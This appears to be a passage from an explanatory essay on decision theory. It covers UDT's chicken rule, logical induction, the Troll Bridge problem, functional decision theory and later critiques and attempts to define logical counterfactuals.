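Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the always-Low program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. Excluding it would require specifying how complex a program must be before it has options. Proof-based UDT is a promising way for one program to choose, but it does not define the best action for every agent.

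The escape also depends on UDT's tendency to take an action if PA proves that UDT will not take it, because the search would treat that action as leading to the best outcome. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", and some agents have an explicit *chicken rule* requiring them to take any action that they can prove they will not take. MIRI reported in 2014 that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had shown that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own proof search.

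### Probabilities for unproved claims

Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Such a theory would let an agent assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved, including claims about what programs output. No satisfactory theory existed when they wrote. *Logical Induction* (2016) supplied one, with a proof that a computable algorithm can satisfy the theory's central criterion.

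*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the criterion with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 50 per cent means anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time earns unlimited profits from these prices with limited risk.

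This is an advance on Dai's unexplained subroutine. An agent with such beliefs could compare expected utilities even where it can prove nothing, by conditioning on the claim that its algorithm returns a given action. But accurate beliefs do not guarantee sensible conditional beliefs. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a world that gives the agent 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent is nearly certain of two claims: "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both claims are then true, the first because its premise is false, so scoring the agent's beliefs for accuracy would never expose the mistake.

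*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can happen in the market. An agent chooses between 5 and 10 and receives what it chooses. One trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The agent takes the 5, which voids the bets about the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat this forever. Commenters on the post point out that a logical inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved would handle this example. But probabilities were meant to cover choices for which no proof is within reach.

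The agent could instead occasionally try actions at random. But it might try something disastrous, and in Newcomblike problems it would learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent also receives a large reward if a predictor, with no more knowledge than the agent, expects it to take the 5. The predictor cannot foresee the random trials, so the large reward doesn't depend on which action a trial selects. The agent learns that taking the 10 always yields more, so it reasons as CDT does, takes the 10 almost every time and loses the large reward.

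The post's other obstacle is the lack of a way to be updateless about computations. Suppose the agent has computed a mathematical fact that a predictor does not know, a bit that is either 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes the 10. Poker is similar, because how players play a weak hand affects what opponents infer about a strong one. If the bit were an ordinary observation, policy selection would solve the problem by returning to the agent's beliefs before it looked. A logical inductor has no earlier set of beliefs that would serve this purpose. The UDT agent that had computed the human's 9 faced a similar problem.

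### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has its own difficulty. In Troll Bridge, a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10. The agent looks for proofs of each action's utility, takes the action with the highest proven utility, and stays if there is a tie or no proof.

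The trouble comes from Löb's theorem. It states that if PA proves "if PA proves *P*, then *P*", then PA proves *P*. Let *P* be "crossing leads to −10". The argument, which PA can carry out, runs like this:

1. Suppose that PA proves *P* and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also found a proof that crossing leads to something better.
3. PA has then proved incompatible things about an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
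4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

So PA proves that *P* holds if PA proves *P*. By Löb's theorem PA proves *P*, and the agent stays where it is.

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. Oddly, though, the agent stays because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

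In a version with probabilities, the decision itself looks wrong. The agent now follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it refuses to cross even if an explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit. Crossing at random as a test doesn't help if the troll blows up the bridge then too. According to the post, an agent based on logical induction could even cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, until it found the proof and never crossed again.

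One commenter finds the reasoning sane because an agent that crossed would have had to trust a proof of its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system has such a proof. The reply is that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before deciding whether it is foolish. A player who reasons "I would only play this if I had gone mad, so the rest of my game would be terrible" may reject a good move merely because she was going to reject it. The reply convincingly explains what is wrong with the counterfactual but does not supply a better one. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the false implications it was meant to prevent.

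Abram Demski suggests a solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, since a bettor could otherwise exploit the difference to guarantee the agent a loss. But he would not calculate the counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones. An agent that expects 10 from crossing could then keep that expectation even in the hypothetical case where PA has proved that crossing is bad. It would cross in that case because it expects 10, so the second step of the proof fails and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. Demski stipulates the right expectations in this example. A general theory would need rules that lead an agent to learn them, and he wrote that he had not yet constructed such a theory.

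## What did functional decision theory add, and does it need logical counterfactuals?

Neither the graph nor the proof search defines the best action for every agent. In two later papers, Soares kept the graph and argued that an agent that has one should use it to choose an action. He wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. The theory they defend, functional decision theory (FDT), is close to the graphical version of UDT, but the papers are written for philosophers and compare FDT with CDT and EDT on the standard puzzles.

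### Intervening on the algorithm

An agent that follows CDT evaluates an option by intervening on the node for its action. An agent that follows FDT intervenes on the node for the output of its own decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares give this rule:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for its graph, *x* for its observations and *V* for the utility of the outcome. E means expected value, and "do" is Pearl's intervention. FDT appears on both sides of the equation, but this is harmless because inside the brackets it names a variable in the agent's model. The agent can name the output of its own function before computing it.

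The graph must show every *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336. If we suppose that this calculation has a different result, we must suppose that both displays change. The calculators don't need to exchange signals or share an origin, since aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would write something different if the display were different.

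In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision function to both the agent's action and the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT still puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead, because its graph has no arrow from the action to the prediction.

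An agent that follows FDT can work out that it will take one box, so it is almost sure that the opaque box is full. It still has no reason to take both boxes, because to evaluate that option it must suppose that its decision function outputs "both", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

The same reasoning applies even if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent does not update its probabilities on what it sees, but intervenes on a different variable, the output of its function when both boxes are full. If the agent would take both boxes whenever the second was empty, one-boxing on seeing the million is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. FDT thus includes much of what policy selection does. Yudkowsky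 and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, though they expect the difference to matter only in problems with several agents.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case that separates FDT from CDT more sharply than Newcomb's problem does. Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be, tells a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. In either city she gets 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if he is not. On Olympus she gets 500 if she meets Death, because she may then talk to the gods, and loses 1 if she does not. Wherever Death is, each city is better than the mountain, so CDT never recommends climbing. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she will get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT both recommend the climb.

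Both papers reuse Evidential Blackmail, under the name *XOR Blackmail*, to separate FDT from EDT. The termite infestation costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000. The agent's function affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. With *t* as the probability of termites, Levinstein and Soares put the expected loss at 1,001,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) for an agent that would pay and 1,000,000*t* for one that would refuse. The first figure is slightly too high, because an agent that would pay gets no letter when there are termites and so keeps its $1,000. The correct loss is 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*), and refusing is still better.

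### Who draws the graph?

All these results depend on having the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and works out what the world would be like if that sentence were true. They did not know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as an input, just as CDT takes a causal graph.

Causal decision theory can draw on Pearl's account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT had no equivalent account for logical dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is essentially the problem that Soares and Fallenstein had left unsolved.

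FDT's recommendation can depend on which graph it is given, and its formula cannot determine which graph is right. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would prefer a world without them, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press it, and you do not want to die. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to make certain choices, so their graph has an arrow from your algorithm to your psychopathy, and FDT recommends not pressing. They also mention a model in which psychopathy bypasses your reasoning and partly controls your actions directly. That model has no such arrow, so FDT would recommend pressing if you were unlikely enough to be a psychopath in the first place.

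Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This is weaker support than it seems, because a mathematician exploring a conjecture doesn't know whether it is false, whereas an agent may have to suppose that it gives an output it has already ruled out.

### Supposing something impossible

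Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that such suppositions make sense. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the second box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill adds that the laws of physics rely on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 have a different sum, he imagines one without atoms.

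Schwarz's next worry is that FDT's suppositions conflict with ordinary probability theory, which does not let an agent be certain of some claims while doubting what they imply. An agent that supposes its decision procedure has a false output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the output is something else. Abram Demski replied, in comments on MacAskill's essay, that logical induction describes what agents can reasonably believe before they have worked out every implication. He conceded that it had so far yielded only a kind of conditional probability, not the counterfactuals that FDT needs.

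Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), offers a more direct solution. He distinguishes the agent's "not" from the "not" a theorist uses to describe the agent. When an agent supposes a contradiction, we can read its "not" in a non-classical way, so that "A and not A" can be true. The theorist's "not" keeps its usual meaning. The agent can then give "A and not A" a probability of 1 while the theorist's probabilities obey the standard rules. This also avoids the round square problem, since a contradiction in the agent's language no longer implies everything.

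Kocurek's solution removes the charge of incoherence but leaves Schwarz's third worry, about what else should stay fixed when we suppose that FDT had a different output in one problem, such as its outputs in other problems or the actions of its other followers. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Kocurek says that an agent should consider only "reasonable" reinterpretations and that what is reasonable depends on context, but he does not claim to have a complete theory.

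### Is the supposition impossible?

Kocurek also argues that most people never need to suppose anything impossible. If 42 wins a lottery, the winning number could have been odd, because another number could have won, even though 42 itself could not have been odd. Likewise, a person could have had a different decision algorithm, even though a given function could not have had a different output. If she had been someone whose algorithm recommends one box, the predictor would have examined a different sort of person and made a different prediction. Schwarz had similarly suggested that an agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

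The exception is an agent that is certain it would run this function whatever the function's output. Kocurek's examples include a decision theorist who is sure she would follow her theory whatever it recommended, and artificial agents that can read their own source code. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with artificial agents of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a related proposal, in which an agent considers how well it would do with each of various other decision functions and acts as the best of them would. They objected that Newcomb's predictor predicts the function the agent actually has. For the prediction to change, the agent must suppose that all predictors of this function predict as if it behaved differently, so the agent is again supposing something impossible.

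This objection is weak against Kocurek's version if the predictor examined the agent, because the predictor would have made a different prediction after examining a different agent. It is stronger if the other party is a twin who arrived at the same algorithm independently. If the agent had used a different algorithm, the twin would still have used the original one, so supposing this possible case gives the agent no reason to cooperate.

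An agent's knowledge of its own code may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. The agent can still suppose that its programmers wrote something else, as people often suppose things they know to be false. But many programs would give the desired output, and they may differ in other ways that matter, so the agent would need a rule for choosing which one to suppose.

### Which systems run the agent's algorithm?

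MacAskill raises a different objection, which would apply even if we had a perfect theory of impossible suppositions. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a process runs very many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

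Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge, but thinks there must be facts about which computations are running, partly because he would want to use them to decide which organisms suffer. He assumes that a good account of computation would not count every process as running every algorithm. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals could be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities. The first reply will not persuade someone who rejects a computational view of the mind. The second may be acceptable for an agent's own reasoning, but it means that two designers could define "the best available action" differently without either being wrong.

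MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run anything like your algorithm. For example, a predictor might just ask where you are from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The natural reading of FDT treats this as only a correlation and recommends taking both boxes, although one-boxing was supposed to be a main attraction of the theory. Levinstein and Soares accept this result in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. But they also say that Death might look up the traveller's location in a reliable appointment book, and that the book's contents would still depend on her algorithm. Without an account of dependence, one cannot tell which predictors are like the book and which are like the eye colour test. MacAskill therefore calls FDT a "promissory note".

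Demski is not sure that one-boxing is right against such crude predictors. He also thinks nationality could involve some dependence. If a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose, then supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that the others did too. But a change in a tenth of Scots might not change the prediction.

### Defining logical causation

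MIRI has since turned mainly to other work. Its January 2024 strategy update ranked technical research below policy and public communication. Others have continued to look for a definition. In *Operationalizing FDT*, a March 2026 post, Vivek Hebbar tries to define the arrows using *conditional independence*, which researchers also use to find causal graphs. Two facts are conditionally independent if, once you know some third fact, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. A causal graph implies a pattern of such independences, so one can check the graph against an agent's probabilities.

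An agent that has already proved the relevant facts gives them all a probability of 1, so it has no correlations to check. Hebbar suggests returning to an earlier state of belief, such as an earlier step of a logical inductor. Another option is to count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes a shorter proof than the two separate proofs combined. A commenter objects that this detects only positive dependence, because having a proof of one claim cannot make another harder to prove.

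Hebbar also specifies that an intervention on a logical fact, such as an algorithm's output, should make the agent forget any consequences of that fact she has observed. In a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver rescues a stranded hitchhiker only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. In Hebbar's version, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, so an algorithm that pays gets 999 and one that does not gets 0. Once in town, the hitchhiker has observed a consequence of her algorithm's output. Unless the intervention makes her forget this observation, she will reason that she is safe either way and refuse to pay. Ordinary causal interventions avoid this problem because nobody has yet observed the effects of a future action.

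Hebbar's procedure is more explicit than anything in the FDT papers, but the modeller still starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until the independences fit. Different graphs can fit the same independences but imply different effects of interventions. Hebbar expects that the modeller can usually choose between them given a rich enough set of facts.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

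Demski once argued that every decision theory will need logical counterfactuals, because physics is mathematics, so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. Another commenter replied that one can change the state of a physical system partway through and calculate what follows, without assuming that any mathematics is false. Demski then withdrew the argument.

The main alternative is to apply EDT to policies. An agent that does this refuses Evidential Blackmail, takes one box and cooperates with its copy, and it needs no graph. Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned an evidential version of FDT, which would condition on the function's output instead of intervening on it. They did not adopt it, because nobody had defined probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence.

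Evaluating policies instead of actions does not solve all of EDT's problems, however. It does not help with the agent that almost always chooses a poor action and chooses the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. This agent observes nothing before choosing, so its policies are just its actions, and EDT may still rank the best one below the poor one. A defender of EDT can reply that a sensible agent would never have formed this habit, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best action for any agent, including one with a bad habit.

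Hebbar gives another possible counterexample. Early in life, before you have ever thought about policies, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to prevent your death, but conditional on burning it you survive, so EDT recommends burning it. You have no earlier plan to fall back on. If you used a logical graph with no arrow from the burning to the death, you would keep the money. Hebbar doubts that anyone could find such a proof unless there were a real logical connection, and is unsure whether the evidential answer is wrong.

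*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that an agent's prior probabilities could replace many of the arrows. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. In their most general form, they start with a prior that gives more weight to universes that a shorter program can describe. A program can describe two agents that share much of their code more briefly than two unrelated agents of the same complexity. The prior therefore links an agent's choices to those of similar agents without anyone having to identify the copies. The paper proves that some such link exists whichever universal programming language one uses to measure length, and that there is no limit to how strong it can be.

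This is a promising answer to the problem that disguised copies posed for graphical UDT, but the strength of each link depends on the choice of language. The paper also proves that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn the best response, even if their prior includes the true universe. It describes the agents' reasoning as evidential, so they would presumably pay in Evidential Blackmail once the message had arrived, unless they chose their policies beforehand.
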